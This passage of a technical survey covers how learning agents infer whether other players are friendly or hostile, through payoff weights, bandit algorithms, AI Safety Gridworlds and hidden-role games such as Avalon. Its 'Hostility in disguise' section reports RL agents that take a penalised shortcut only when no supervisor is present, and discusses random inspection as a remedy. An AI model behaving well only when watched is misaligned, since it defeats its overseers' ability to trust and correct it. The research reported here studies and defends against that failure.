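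The small bonus of 0.1 limits exploitation. Against a self-interested player, the learner's estimate settles near 0, so it gives up a point only if the other gains more than 10. Against a hostile player, it considers only its own payoff. This argument rests on the size of the bonus and is not a proven bound like M-Qubed's, and the opponents that changed during the tests did so at random. An opponent that knew the rule could do favours that barely reduced its own payoff until the learner became generous, then exploit it until the estimate fell again.

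The method also depends on the variety of games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, two of these learners would get stuck defecting. Each starts with an estimate of 0, sets its own attitude to 0.1 and defects. Each then learns only that the other's weight is below 1/3, which lowers its estimate to about −0.6. Random 16-action games usually include some action that helps the other player at a smaller loss to oneself, which a player at 0.1 is willing to take.

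### Social value orientation

Psychologists measure the same trade-off as an angle, called social value orientation. With a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, the angle shows the direction in which the person would like to move. The weight $w$ is the tangent of that angle, so self-interest is 0°, equal concern is 45° and pure rivalry is −45°. At 90° only the other's payoff counts.

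A common test has six items, each offering nine ways to divide points between oneself and another person. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), who use it in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, give the formula

$$\text{angle} = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average given to the other} - 50}{\text{average kept} - 50}\right)$$

Scores below −12.04° count as competitive, those up to 22.45° as individualist, those up to 57.15° as cooperative, and higher ones as altruistic.

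The test is too coarse to predict behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. A player with $w = 0.01$ and one with $w = 0.35$ would make the same six choices, keeping an average of 92.5 points and giving an average of 55.8. Both score 7.8° and count as individualists, but only the second would cooperate in the dilemma.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave learning agents such angles as targets for how rewards should be divided. An agent's payoff was its own reward minus a penalty for the gap between its target angle and the actual one. An agent with a 45° target was therefore penalized for earning more or less than the others' average, which differs from being rewarded for a larger total.

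They trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time, on two games about collecting apples. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples dies if someone picks the last one. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless some players leave the orchard to clean a river. These are the total rewards, with a measure of equality in brackets (1 means that everyone earned the same):

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
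|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Purely altruistic populations earned a lot, but a few agents collected most of it. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them, so most specialised in helping and a minority in receiving. The problem resembles the contest that Damer and Gini avoid by capping attitude at 1.

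McKee and colleagues credit the mixed populations' success to their diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75° for comparison, which weakens the evidence. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the totals were similar and the uniform populations were slightly more equal. The best Cleanup result may be due as much to the average angle as to the mixture.

The effect of concern for others is clearer. In one mixed Cleanup population, agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) similarly reports that lowering agents' selfishness coefficient from 0.9 to 0.1 raised their contributions in Cleanup.

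### Estimates for people and language models

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimates payoff weights from people's choices in games with random payoffs. On average, people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other person's, a $w$ of about 0.11. A third of them gave the other person's payoff a negative weight. The fitted model also includes envy and guilt, so the 0.11 doesn't capture all of their concern for others.

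For language models, the results depend heavily on how researchers measure the weight placed on another's payoff. Saponara and colleagues gave the six-item test to eight models. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when choosing for itself and as prosocial when predicting a participant's choice. Reversing the order of the options also changed the scores. On average, the scores had no detectable relation to how the models then played the centipede game.

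In that game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and the player who stops gets 75% of it. Suppose a player expects the other to stop at the next turn. At the first turn, stopping gives the player 30 points and the other 10, while passing leads to 20 and 60, so passing is better if $w$ exceeds 0.2. The threshold rises to about 0.69 by the fifth turn, so the game tests several levels of concern at once.

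The models had no stable orientation of their own, but they could usually act out one they were given. Saponara and colleagues gave the models human participants' test answers and told them to act accordingly. Models with more prosocial profiles were generally less likely to stop, and the gap between the models' play and people's shrank by an average of 25% in one version of the game and 36% in another. In the first version, however, tossing a coin at every turn still matched human play more closely than all but two of the models did. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), models with low assigned angles likewise rejected more trades and made more selfish offers.

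A low contribution in a game can mean that an agent doesn't care about its partner, or that it failed to think ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates payoff weights together with short-sightedness, habit and random error. Three language models played three social dilemmas and took 15 choice tests, ten established and five designed for the study. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict play in the dilemmas, but a model fitted to one dilemma helped predict play in the others. A language-model agent's play in another game is therefore better evidence of how it will treat a partner than its answers to choice tests.

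Some published "social weights" are not payoff weights. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents running on Llama-3.3-70B decide how far to go into territory where both the rewards and the risk of attack increased. Their weight measures how far an agent moved towards the choice it expected its partner to make. They report an average of 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for people, with 42% of the agents at or below 0. This is not a payoff weight because the partners shared every gain and loss equally, so neither could give up points for the other.

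### Harm without intent

Yang and Parasuraman (2023), in *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, classify other agents by their effect on the learner. They give a robot a set of needs, such as safety, energy and the ability to do its task, and compare those needs with and without the other agent present:

$$\Delta = \text{needs with the other agent present} - \text{needs without it}$$

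The other agent is an adversary if $\Delta$ is positive, friendly if it is negative and neutral if it is zero.

Suppose a robot is carrying parts down a narrow corridor when a second robot from the same team comes the other way. The second robot has $w = 1$ and is willing to help, but the first has to stop and wait, which uses energy. The needs rule therefore classifies the second robot as an adversary. It also classifies a boulder as an adversary, as Yang and Parasuraman acknowledge in a footnote about obstacles. A rival whose goal is for the first robot to fail, but which happens to clear snow from its path, counts as friendly.

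This is reasonable for planning a route, since the same detour is needed whether a guard or a boulder blocks the way. It is less useful for deciding how to deal with the other agent, because a threat or a favour may change what a guard does but has no effect on a boulder. Yang and Parasuraman do distinguish intentional from unintentional adversaries, but that distinction doesn't come from the formula.

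The label also depends on what the learner could achieve alone. Suppose that mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 1, and that a higher payoff means lower needs. If the learner would get 0 alone, the other player counts as friendly even when both defect. If the learner would get 2 alone, the same defector counts as an adversary.

Yang and Parasuraman then model two mutually adversarial groups as players in a zero-sum game, but their definition of an adversary doesn't imply that the game is zero-sum. In the corridor, each robot raises the other's needs, so they are mutual adversaries, but both do better if one backs up than if they block each other until their batteries run out.

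## Testing an unknown player's attitude and the cost of the test

A learner can test another player's attitude by changing its own strategy and watching for a reaction. But the other player can only react to a strategy it can predict, and being predictable is dangerous if that player is hostile.

### Inferring β from the other player's moves

The reaction formula gives the probability of each of the other player's actions for a given β, habit and learner's strategy. Ortega and Legg point out that a learner can run it in reverse with Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate value of β. After every round, it multiplies each value's probability by the chance that this value gave to the action it has just seen:

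$$\Pr(\beta \mid b_1,\dots,b_t) \;\propto\; \Pr(\beta)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma_\beta(b_\tau \mid \pi_\tau)$$

Here $\pi_\tau$ is the learner's strategy in round $\tau$, and $\sigma_\beta$ is the other player's response to it.

Suppose that in the matching game the other player habitually chooses left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. If the learner always picks left, a friendly player (β = 1) rewards it in 64% of rounds and a hostile one (β = −1) in 20%. Each reward multiplies the odds of "friendly" by 0.644/0.197, or about 3.3, and each round without a reward multiplies them by 0.356/0.803, or about 0.44. If the player is friendly, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.6 in a typical round, so they rise from even to 19 to 1 after about six rounds.

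If the learner tosses a fair coin instead, a friendly player and a hostile one would both follow their habit and choose left 40% of the time. This hedging protects the learner, but the other player's choice no longer changes the odds that the player is friendly, because both hypotheses predict the same behavior.

Coin tossing reveals the other player's habit, which the learner may not know. The learner can therefore use it to tell the friendly player from an indifferent one that habitually picks left 64% of the time, because only the friendly player drops back to 40% during coin tossing.

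Finer distinctions take more rounds. An agent that always chooses left needs about 24 rounds to tell a friendly player from an indifferent one at odds of 19 to 1, and about 46 to tell β = −1 from β = −2.

### Choosing a cheap test

Always picking left earns about 0.2 a round from the hostile player, while the coin earns 0.5, so this test costs about 0.3 a round. Other tests have different costs:

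| Learner's strategy | Reward from friend (β = 1) | Reward from foe (β = −1) | Rounds to reach 19 to 1 if friend | Rounds to reach 19 to 1 if foe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.64 | 0.20 | 6 | 7 |
| Always right | 0.80 | 0.36 | 7 | 6 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.53 | 0.51 | about 155 | about 150 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | never | never |

Always picking right is the better test. It reveals a foe in six rounds, and the learner loses about 0.9 points in total, compared with about 2 points when always picking left. The player's habit favours right, which limits the damage a hostile player does there. If the learner knows the habit, it should test with the option that the habit favours.

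Leaning only slightly to the right is even safer against a foe, because it earns 0.51 and so loses nothing compared with the coin. But if the player is a friend, the learner needs about 155 rounds to find out, and in each of them it earns 0.53 when it could have had 0.80, a total loss of more than 40 points.

If there is a 50% chance that the other player is a friend, always picking right is worthwhile from the first round, since it averages 0.58. If the chance is below about 32%, the test lowers the learner's expected reward at first but can still raise the total reward over a long game. With 100 rounds left, six rounds of testing risk about 0.9 points for a possible gain of about 30.

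All these figures apply to a player that already knows the learner's strategy. A player that has to work it out from past moves will react late, so the learner has to keep using each test strategy for a while before drawing conclusions.

### Thompson sampling in reactive bandits

In *Reactive bandits with attitude*, Ortega and colleagues use Thompson sampling to decide when to test. In every round, the learner draws one set of parameters at random from its current beliefs, plays the best strategy for those parameters, and updates its beliefs with the result. A learner that gives "friendly" a probability of 10% plays as if it had a friend in about a tenth of rounds, so it tests less often as evidence against friendliness builds up.

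Their slot machines pay rewards that follow a bell curve and have a single attitude parameter, which runs from hostile through indifferent to cooperative. For this case they derived the exact best long-run strategy to compare the learner with. According to Ortega and colleagues' poster, the learner found the true parameter very quickly, and its mix of arms converged to the best mix. They also tested UCB1, a standard algorithm that was designed for machines that ignore the learner and pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. It did not converge to the best mix.

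The Thompson learner had an advantage because its model had the same form as the machine it faced. Ortega and Legg caution that inferring attitude from repeated play requires assumptions their one-round model doesn't need, such as that the other player's attitude and habit don't change.

### A test for anticipation

Ortega and Legg also propose a test that doesn't require a model of the other player's habit or response. The learner varies its strategy $\pi$, records its own action $a$ and the other player's action $b$, and estimates the conditional mutual information $I(\pi; b \mid a)$. This measures how much knowing the strategy helps an observer predict the other player's action when the observer already knows the learner's action. If the other player has no access to the strategy, the value is 0, even if that player sees and responds to the learner's action. A value above 0 means that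 the other player has some information about the private strategy.

For example, the learner might pick left 90% of the time in half the rounds and 10% in the other half. In the rounds where it picks left, an indifferent player with the usual habit puts the reward on the left 40% of the time under both strategies. The friendly player (β = 1) puts it there 60% of the time under the left-leaning strategy and 23% under the right-leaning one. For the friendly player, the mutual information between the learner's strategy and the reward's location in these rounds is about 0.04 bits.

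For the hostile player (β = −1), the two percentages swap and the mutual information is the same, so the test detects a reaction but not its direction. To find the direction, the learner has to check whether leaning towards an option makes the reward appear there more or less often.

The test also has some practical traps:

- The strategies have to overlap. If the learner compares "always left" with "always right", its action already gives away its strategy, and the mutual information is 0 whatever the other player does.
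- Estimates from limited data come out above 0 by chance. After 100 rounds, an indifferent player would still produce an estimate of 0.04 bits or more about 6% of the time, so a reliable answer here takes a few hundred rounds.
- A player that drifts for its own reasons can look reactive if the learner uses one strategy early and the other late. Switching at random times avoids this, but each spell has to be long enough for a slow player to react.

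### The friend-or-foe gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small benchmark for the problem. An agent starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, and must guess which box holds a reward. In two of the rooms, another player predicts the agent's choice from its past choices, giving more weight to recent ones.

| Room | Who places the reward | Best policy |
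|---|---|---|
| Green | A friend, in the box it expects the agent to choose | Pick either box and stick to it |
| White | Chance | Learn which box pays more often |
| Red | A foe, in the box it thinks the agent is least likely to choose | Choose at random |

Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents. Rainbow learns the value of each action, while A2C adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. Both did well in the green room, and Rainbow also did well in the white room in most runs. In the red room, Rainbow repeatedly walked into a wall until a random exploratory move carried it left or right, which made its choice of box unpredictable. This worked until the training schedule cut exploration to about 1% of moves, which left Rainbow nearly deterministic, and it then did poorly. A2C learned a randomized policy and came close to the best score in all three rooms.

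The scores are somewhat inflated because Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of the 20 runs. They also trained each agent in one room at a time, so no agent had to work out which room it was in. The benchmark therefore tested whether one learning method could find a suitable strategy for each attitude, not whether an agent could recognise the attitude.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have returned to the environment. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, studied the foe with rewards of +50 and −50. A later version of this work, *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), compares three learners in a simplified game without the grid:

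- An ordinary Q-learner, which ignored the foe, averaged close to −20.
- A learner that tracked the foe's recent choices, and gradually forgot older ones, averaged 0. This is the security value.
- A learner that modelled the foe as someone tracking the learner's own choices averaged around 40.

The last result is possible even against a foe because this foe is predictable too. It always puts the reward in the box that the learner has chosen less often lately, so a learner that alternated between the boxes would find the reward every time after the first round. The advice to randomise in the red room holds for an agent without memory, and Leike and colleagues used the best memoryless policy as their yardstick. An agent with memory can exploit this foe, so the best reply depends on how a player makes its predictions as well as on whether it is hostile.

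Overrating an opponent can also hurt a learner. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a learner designed to play against a sophisticated opponent failed to exploit a simpler one because it assumed the opponent had more foresight than it did. The learner overcame this problem by keeping models of both kinds of opponent and counting which predicted better. Using several models also helped in the game of Chicken against LOQA, a method that tries to influence how its opponent learns. A learner with a single fixed model of LOQA expected it to yield, and both players got −4, the worst outcome. A learner with several models recognised that LOQA would not yield, so it yielded and got −2.

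In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models from 2025 a text version of the gridworld test. The models got no explanation of the goal and a history of only four steps. They averaged 22, 28, 32 and 38 points out of about 40. These averages pool the three rooms, so they don't show whether any model stuck to one box with the friend and randomised against the foe. A good score also wouldn't prove that a model had recognised the other player's attitude. In another of the gridworlds, for example, one model scored well on safety because it had mistaken an off-switch tile for an item to collect.

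### Bandit algorithms for random and hostile rewards

Leike and colleagues pointed to a line of bandit algorithms that do well whether the rewards are random or an adversary picks them, without being told which. A bandit learner repeatedly chooses one of $K$ arms and sees only that arm's reward. Theorists measure its performance by its regret, the gap between its total reward and what the best single arm would have earned.

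Over $T$ rounds with $K$ arms, the best possible guarantee against an adversary is regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. If the rewards are random and one arm is best, regret can be as low as order $\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is how much less arm $i$ pays on average than the best arm. For 10,000 pulls of two arms that pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average, the two expressions come to about 141 and 46, leaving out constant factors.

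The earliest algorithm of this kind, by Bubeck and Slivkins in 2012, worked much like a friend-or-foe classifier. As *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes it, the algorithm tested whether the rewards were consistent with random draws. Later methods dropped the test. The best known is Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin published in 2021. It keeps an estimate $\hat L_i$ of each arm's total loss, dividing each observed loss by the probability of having pulled that arm, so that rarely pulled arms get a fair estimate. It then chooses the probabilities $x_i$ that minimise

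$$\sum_i x_i \hat L_i - \frac{2}{\eta}\sum_i \sqrt{x_i}$$

The solution is $x_i = 1/\big(\eta^2(\hat L_i + c)^2\big)$, where $c$ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The learner plays an arm that looks bad only rarely, but the probability never reaches zero, which protects the learner if an adversary makes that arm good later.

The same rule is also efficient when rewards are random, so the learner gets both guarantees without having to determine which setting it is in. The learning rate $\eta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and a worse arm falls behind by about $\Delta_i$ in each round, so after $t$ rounds its probability is roughly $1/(\Delta_i^2 t)$. Each pull of that arm loses $\Delta_i$ on average, and adding up $1/(\Delta_i t)$ over all rounds gives $\log T/\Delta_i$.

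*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret …* (Zhang, 2026) improves the adversarial guarantee to order $\sqrt{KL^*}$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best arm. If that arm loses 100 times in 10,000 rounds, the bound falls from about 141 to 14, again ignoring constants. Earlier algorithms had an extra logarithmic factor in this bound. Zhang's algorithm does not need to know $L^*$ or the number of rounds in advance, and it keeps the logarithmic guarantee for random rewards.

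Finding the best arm is harder than earning well in both settings. *Best of both worlds* (2026) shows that no learner can identify the best arm with optimal error rates in both settings at once.

### Why there is no friendly case

Ortega and Legg note that these algorithms leave out friendly environments. The reason is that regret is calculated as if the other side's moves would have been the same whatever the learner did. This weakness also leads no-regret learners to defect against tit-for-tat. Suppose the learner always picks left against the friendly player (β = 1). The reward is on the left in 64% of rounds, so always picking right would have earned only 0.36 on this record, and the learner has no regret. But if it had always picked right, the player would have moved the reward to the right, and the learner would have earned 0.80.

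Policy regret fixes this by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned if the other side had reacted to the alternative strategy. In the example, policy regret is 0.16 a round. Ortega and colleagues used a version of this measure to compare their learner with other bandit algorithms. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In its tests, three algorithms designed for changing rewards all fail on a bandit whose rewards depend on the learner's own past pulls.

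Many of the guarantees also concern pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the arm that is best on average over all possible runs. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* warns that a bound on pseudo-regret doesn't limit the expected regret within each run. Suppose the other player tosses a coin once, before the game, to decide which of two arms will give a reward of 1 every round while the other gives 0. Averaged over the two possible games, each arm earns 0.5 a round, so a learner that picks an arm at random each round has no pseudo-regret. But in either game, it misses on average half the reward it would have earned by always choosing the rewarding arm.

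### Players that change

Evidence about a player's attitude goes out of date if the player changes. Suppose the learner always picks right and the player is friendly for 100 rounds, then turns hostile (β = −1). The old evidence is so strong that the learner needs about 89 more rounds to get back to even odds, and it scores about 13 points less than it would by tossing a coin.

The usual safeguard is to give older evidence less weight. Gallego and colleagues multiply their learner's counts of the foe's past actions by 0.8 after every round, which amounts to remembering the last five rounds. In the matching game, a learner that reduces its accumulated evidence by 5% each round would return to even odds about 12 rounds after the change, instead of 89.

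Forgetting prevents the learner from ever becoming very sure of anything. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, a learner that always picks right would typically hold odds of only about 8 to 1 in favour of a real friend, however long the friendship lasts. A few unlucky rounds could then make it doubt the friend. The best rate of forgetting depends on how often players change, which the learner may not know either.

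Change also makes testing less valuable, since the result may soon be out of date. Thompson sampling doesn't account for this. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) presents predictive sampling, which puts less effort into gathering information that will soon stop being useful. The method did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment the paper examined.

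### Hostility in disguise

A hostile player that plans ahead can behave like a friend until the learner trusts it. While it does, a helpful move is exactly as likely from this impostor as from a real friend, so it doesn't change the odds between them. A long run of helpful moves is evidence only against impostors that would have turned hostile by now. If the learner thinks at the start that one in 20 apparent friends is an impostor waiting for a particular high-stakes round, it should still think so after 1,000 helpful rounds if that round hasn't come yet.

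*AI Safety Gridworlds* contains a related problem in which the agent is the player being tested. The agent can take a shortcut to the goal across a tile where it loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. It can see whether the supervisor is there, and the designers want it to stay off the tile in either case. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, so they would have seemed well behaved to anyone who watched only the supervised rounds. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. The language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested were not deceptive in this way, since they preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

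Leike and colleagues discuss random inspection as one remedy, since it always gives the agent a reason to act as if someone were watching. If the agent can't tell when an inspection is taking place, even a 10% chance of one means it loses 3 points on average by crossing the tile, which is enough to deter any short cut that saves less than 3. Inspections take effort, though, and they deter only players that care about the penalty. A player whose sole aim is to do harm once, at the best moment, will accept the penalty.

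The learner has to limit how much that kind of player can take in a single betrayal. Payoff monitoring and loss limits like M-Qubed's stop a run of small losses, but they may also make the learner drop an honest partner after some bad luck. They react only after a loss, so they don't help if one round is worth more than all the others combined.

For such a round, the learner can go back to hedging. In the matching game, tossing a coin guarantees half the stake on average, even against a foe that can react without limit. A real friend (β = 1) would have given a learner that always picks right 0.80 of the stake, so the coin gives up about 0.3 of the stake whenever the friend is real. If betrayal would mean losing the whole stake, the coin has the higher average only when the chance of betrayal in that round is above about 38%. A learner that needs to avoid losing the stake may still prefer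 the coin at a lower risk.

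## Telling allies from enemies among several players

A learner facing one other player needs only one label, but with several players it has to work out who is on whose side, because one player's enemy can be another's ally. Friend-or-foe Q-learning can handle two teams, but someone has to specify which team each player is on.

If nobody tells an agent which players are its allies, evidence about one player also bears on the others. When exactly two of five players are enemies, any reason to suspect one player is a reason to trust the others a little more. Enemies can therefore gain by acting like allies, because suspicion then falls on someone else.

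### One sabotaged mission

Suppose two of five players are enemies, and an outside observer considers all ten possible pairs equally likely. Players A and B go on a mission that each can secretly sabotage, though allies never do. Afterwards everyone learns that exactly one of them sabotaged it.

If enemies always sabotage, exactly one of A and B is an enemy. That leaves six possible pairs of enemies: A with C, D or E, and B with C, D or E. A and B are each in three of the six pairs, so each one's chance of being an enemy rises from 2/5 to 1/2. C, D and E are each in two of the six, so their chances each fall from 2/5 to 1/3.

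Now suppose each enemy on a mission sabotages it with probability $q$, independently of the other. Each of the six pairs above then produces exactly one sabotage with probability $q$. The pair A and B, which was impossible before, does so with probability $2q(1-q)$. Weighting the pairs accordingly gives

$$\Pr(\text{A is an enemy}) = \frac{3q + 2q(1-q)}{6q + 2q(1-q)} = \frac{5-2q}{8-2q}, \qquad \Pr(\text{C is an enemy}) = \frac{1}{4-q}$$

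The same method works for a mission without any sabotage:

| Chance that an enemy sabotages | A or B, after one sabotage | C, D or E, after one sabotage | A or B, after none | C, D or E, after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

After a sabotage, A and B seem more likely to be enemies the more often enemies hold back, because both could be enemies even though only one acted. Two enemies who always sabotage, but agree that only one will act when they share a mission, produce the same figures as $q = 0.5$.

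The last two columns show what an enemy gains by holding back. If the observer believes that enemies always sabotage, one clean mission clears A and B and makes C, D and E twice as suspect as they would be after a sabotage. An observer who knows that enemies hold back half the time is harder to fool, but still lowers the estimated chance that A is an enemy from 0.40 to 0.28. To gain this trust, the enemy has to let a mission succeed.

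The players know more than the outside observer. If A is an ally, A knows that B is the saboteur. If C is an ally, C starts by giving each of the other four players a 1/2 chance of being an enemy. When enemies always sabotage, the mission's result leaves all four chances at 1/2, but C now knows that one enemy is A or B and the other is D or E. A mission by D and E, which had a 1/6 chance of being free of enemies, now has none. A learner that kept only a separate suspicion score for each player would miss this link.

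### DeepRole's joint belief

DeepRole, which Serrino and colleagues built for five-player Avalon, keeps a probability for every complete assignment of roles. Three players are Resistance members and two are Spies. One Resistance member is Merlin, who knows everyone's role, and one Spy is the Assassin. With ten possible pairs of Spies, two choices of Assassin within each pair and three choices of Merlin among the Resistance members, there are 60 assignments.

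In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission and all five vote on the proposal in public. If a majority approves, the people on the mission secretly choose success or failure, and everyone sees how many chose failure. Three failed missions, or five rejected proposals in a row, win the game for the Spies. Three successful missions win it for the Resistance, unless the Assassin then correctly guesses who Merlin is, so Merlin has to hide too. In one game that a human player filmed, Merlin kept voting against missions that included no Spies to seem ignorant.

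Write $\rho$ for an assignment of roles and $h$ for the public record so far. DeepRole's belief is

$$b(\rho \mid h) \;\propto\; b_0(\rho)\; c(\rho,h) \prod_{i=1}^{5} \pi_i(h \mid \rho)$$

Here $b_0$ is the starting belief, which gives each role assignment a probability of 1/60, and $\pi_i(h \mid \rho)$ is the probability that player $i$ would have made its moves if the roles were $\rho$. The factor $c(\rho,h)$ is 0 if the record rules out the assignment and 1 otherwise.

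The factor $c$ is necessary because DeepRole calculates the probabilities one player at a time. Suppose two players go on a mission that fails. Under an assignment in which both belong to the Resistance, each would have chosen success, and neither player's probability reflects the failure. The product could therefore be positive even though the assignment is impossible. DeepRole also uses deduction to fill in hidden moves. If a mission fails and only one person on it is a Spy under a given assignment, that Spy must have caused the failure.

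### Planning with regret and value networks

To choose a move, DeepRole uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that had already produced very strong poker programs. DeepRole simulates play by all five players many times and keeps a regret for each action $a$ in each situation $I$ that a player can distinguish:

$$R_T(I,a) = \max\left\{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v_t(I,a) - v_t(I)\big],\; 0\right\}$$

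In simulation $t$, $v_t(I)$ is the value of the player's current strategy in that situation, and $v_t(I,a)$ is what it would have been if the player had always chosen $a$ there. In the next simulation, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret. If approving a mission has a regret of 3 and rejecting it has a regret of 1, the player approves 75% of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium. This convergence isn't guaranteed with five players, so Serrino and colleagues had to test whether the method works.

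Avalon is also too large to simulate to the end, with at least $10^{56}$ distinguishable situations. DeepRole therefore looks ahead only as far as the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the position there. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of missions won (0 to 2), missions lost (0 to 2) and proposal number (1 to 5). Each network takes the proposer and the 60 probabilities as input and estimates the Resistance's chance of winning under every assignment. Fixed arithmetic then converts these 60 chances into values for each player, given what that player knows.

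Serrino and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game, so that each could use the networks for later stages. Each network trained on 120,000 sample positions that the planner had solved. Training took about 48 hours and used no human games.

### Results with and without people

In simulations without people, Serrino and colleagues filled the fifth seat at a table with either DeepRole or one of five other programs. The alternatives included two kinds of tree search and a hand-written program that reasons logically about roles. DeepRole was the better choice whenever at least two of the other four players were also DeepRole, and in most other cases.

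When Serrino and colleagues replaced the layer that estimates winning chances with a simpler one from a poker program, the networks made larger errors and needed more training data. The resulting agent was weaker than full DeepRole, and an agent that also lacked the deduction step was weaker still. Versions that planned with 100 simulations per move did better than those with 30 or 10.

DeepRole then played with people on a public Avalon website. The human players knew which players were programs and could chat, but DeepRole neither wrote nor read messages. These are the fifth player's win rates:

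| | Four others are DeepRole | Four others are human |
|---|---|---|
| **Fifth player is DeepRole** | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| **Fifth player is human** | 38.8% | 48.1% |

The figures in the left column are strong evidence because both come from well over a thousand games, while DeepRole's 60.0% comes from only 80. DeepRole also happened to be a Spy in 43 of those 80 games (54%), compared with the usual 40%, and Spies win more often. Weighting its results for the normal mix of roles gives about 58%. That is still 10 points above the human figure, but the standard error is nearly 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

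DeepRole's beliefs about who the Spies were help explain its results. In games where it was in the Resistance with four humans, it had usually identified the Spies quickly when three missions succeeded, and had often come to the wrong conclusion when three failed.

### What enemies gain from hidden roles

At tables with five DeepRole players, the Resistance won only 34% of games. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculated how well the Resistance could do with ideal communication. In its model, most players are allies who don't know who is on their side, and a minority are enemies who know everyone's team. The allies commit to a joint strategy, including what messages they will send, and the enemies respond as damagingly as possible. The allies' best strategy against such a response is a hidden-role equilibrium.

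In the model, the enemies know the allies' plan and can imitate it. If the enemies had to commit to a strategy first, the allies could agree on a password that the enemies don't know and announce it at the start to identify each other.

A small voting game shows how much an enemy can gain by imitating an ally. Two allies and one enemy talk and then elect one of the three, and the elected player's team wins. If the enemy talks exactly as an ally would, the allies can do no better than elect someone at random, so they win 2/3 of the time. But if the allies' cards carry different letters, X and Y, and all three players must announce one of these letters at the same time, the allies can always win. Whichever letter the enemy announces, it matches only one ally, so the allies elect the player whose letter nobody else announced.

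In other games, hidden roles hurt allies much more. Suppose the allies win only if every one of them correctly names all the enemies. With five players and two enemies, allies who knew the teams would always win. If the teams are hidden and the enemies imitate allies perfectly, the best the allies can do is agree to name one of the ten possible pairs, so they win 10% of the time. Carminati and colleagues prove that this tenfold loss is the worst possible in any game with five players and two enemies that the allies would be sure to win if the teams were public.

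They also found the exact value of several versions of Avalon. With five players and ideal play on both sides, the Resistance wins 30% of games without special roles and 66.7% with Merlin. If one Spy is hidden from Merlin, the Resistance's win rate falls to 41%. The ideal strategies rely on private messages and cryptographic protocols, which let the players act as if a trustworthy go-between were collecting everyone's information and advising them.

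DeepRole's 34% is far below the 66.7% for nearly the same game. DeepRole can't send messages, and its planning method may not find the best strategy for a team. On the website, where people could chat, Resistance teams won 40% of all-human games.

### The relation and danger networks

DeepRole infers roles from an explicit model of how each player would act. *Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead trains neural networks to classify players directly from the record of play. It uses Red-10, a four-player card game in which the first player to run out of cards wins for their whole team. Players holding a red ten form one team and the rest form the other. Someone with one red ten doesn't know who has the other. In about 24% of deals, one player holds both and plays alone against three.

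The relation network takes in the player's cards and everyone's past moves. For each of the other three players, it outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that they are a teammate. From the same input, the danger network outputs a single number for the risk of trusting the wrong player. The agent cooperates with each player whose confidence is higher than the risk and competes with the others. It then picks the matching policy from a set prepared for the different ways the teams can sit around the table.

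Han and colleagues trained the agent in three stages:

1. They trained the policies with the teams known.
2. They trained the two networks on recorded games. The relation network's target was 1 for a real teammate and 0 for an opponent. The danger network's target at step $t$ of a game that lasted $T$ steps was $t/T$.
3. They adjusted both networks to increase the agent's expected winnings minus a penalty for errors in the second stage's predictions.

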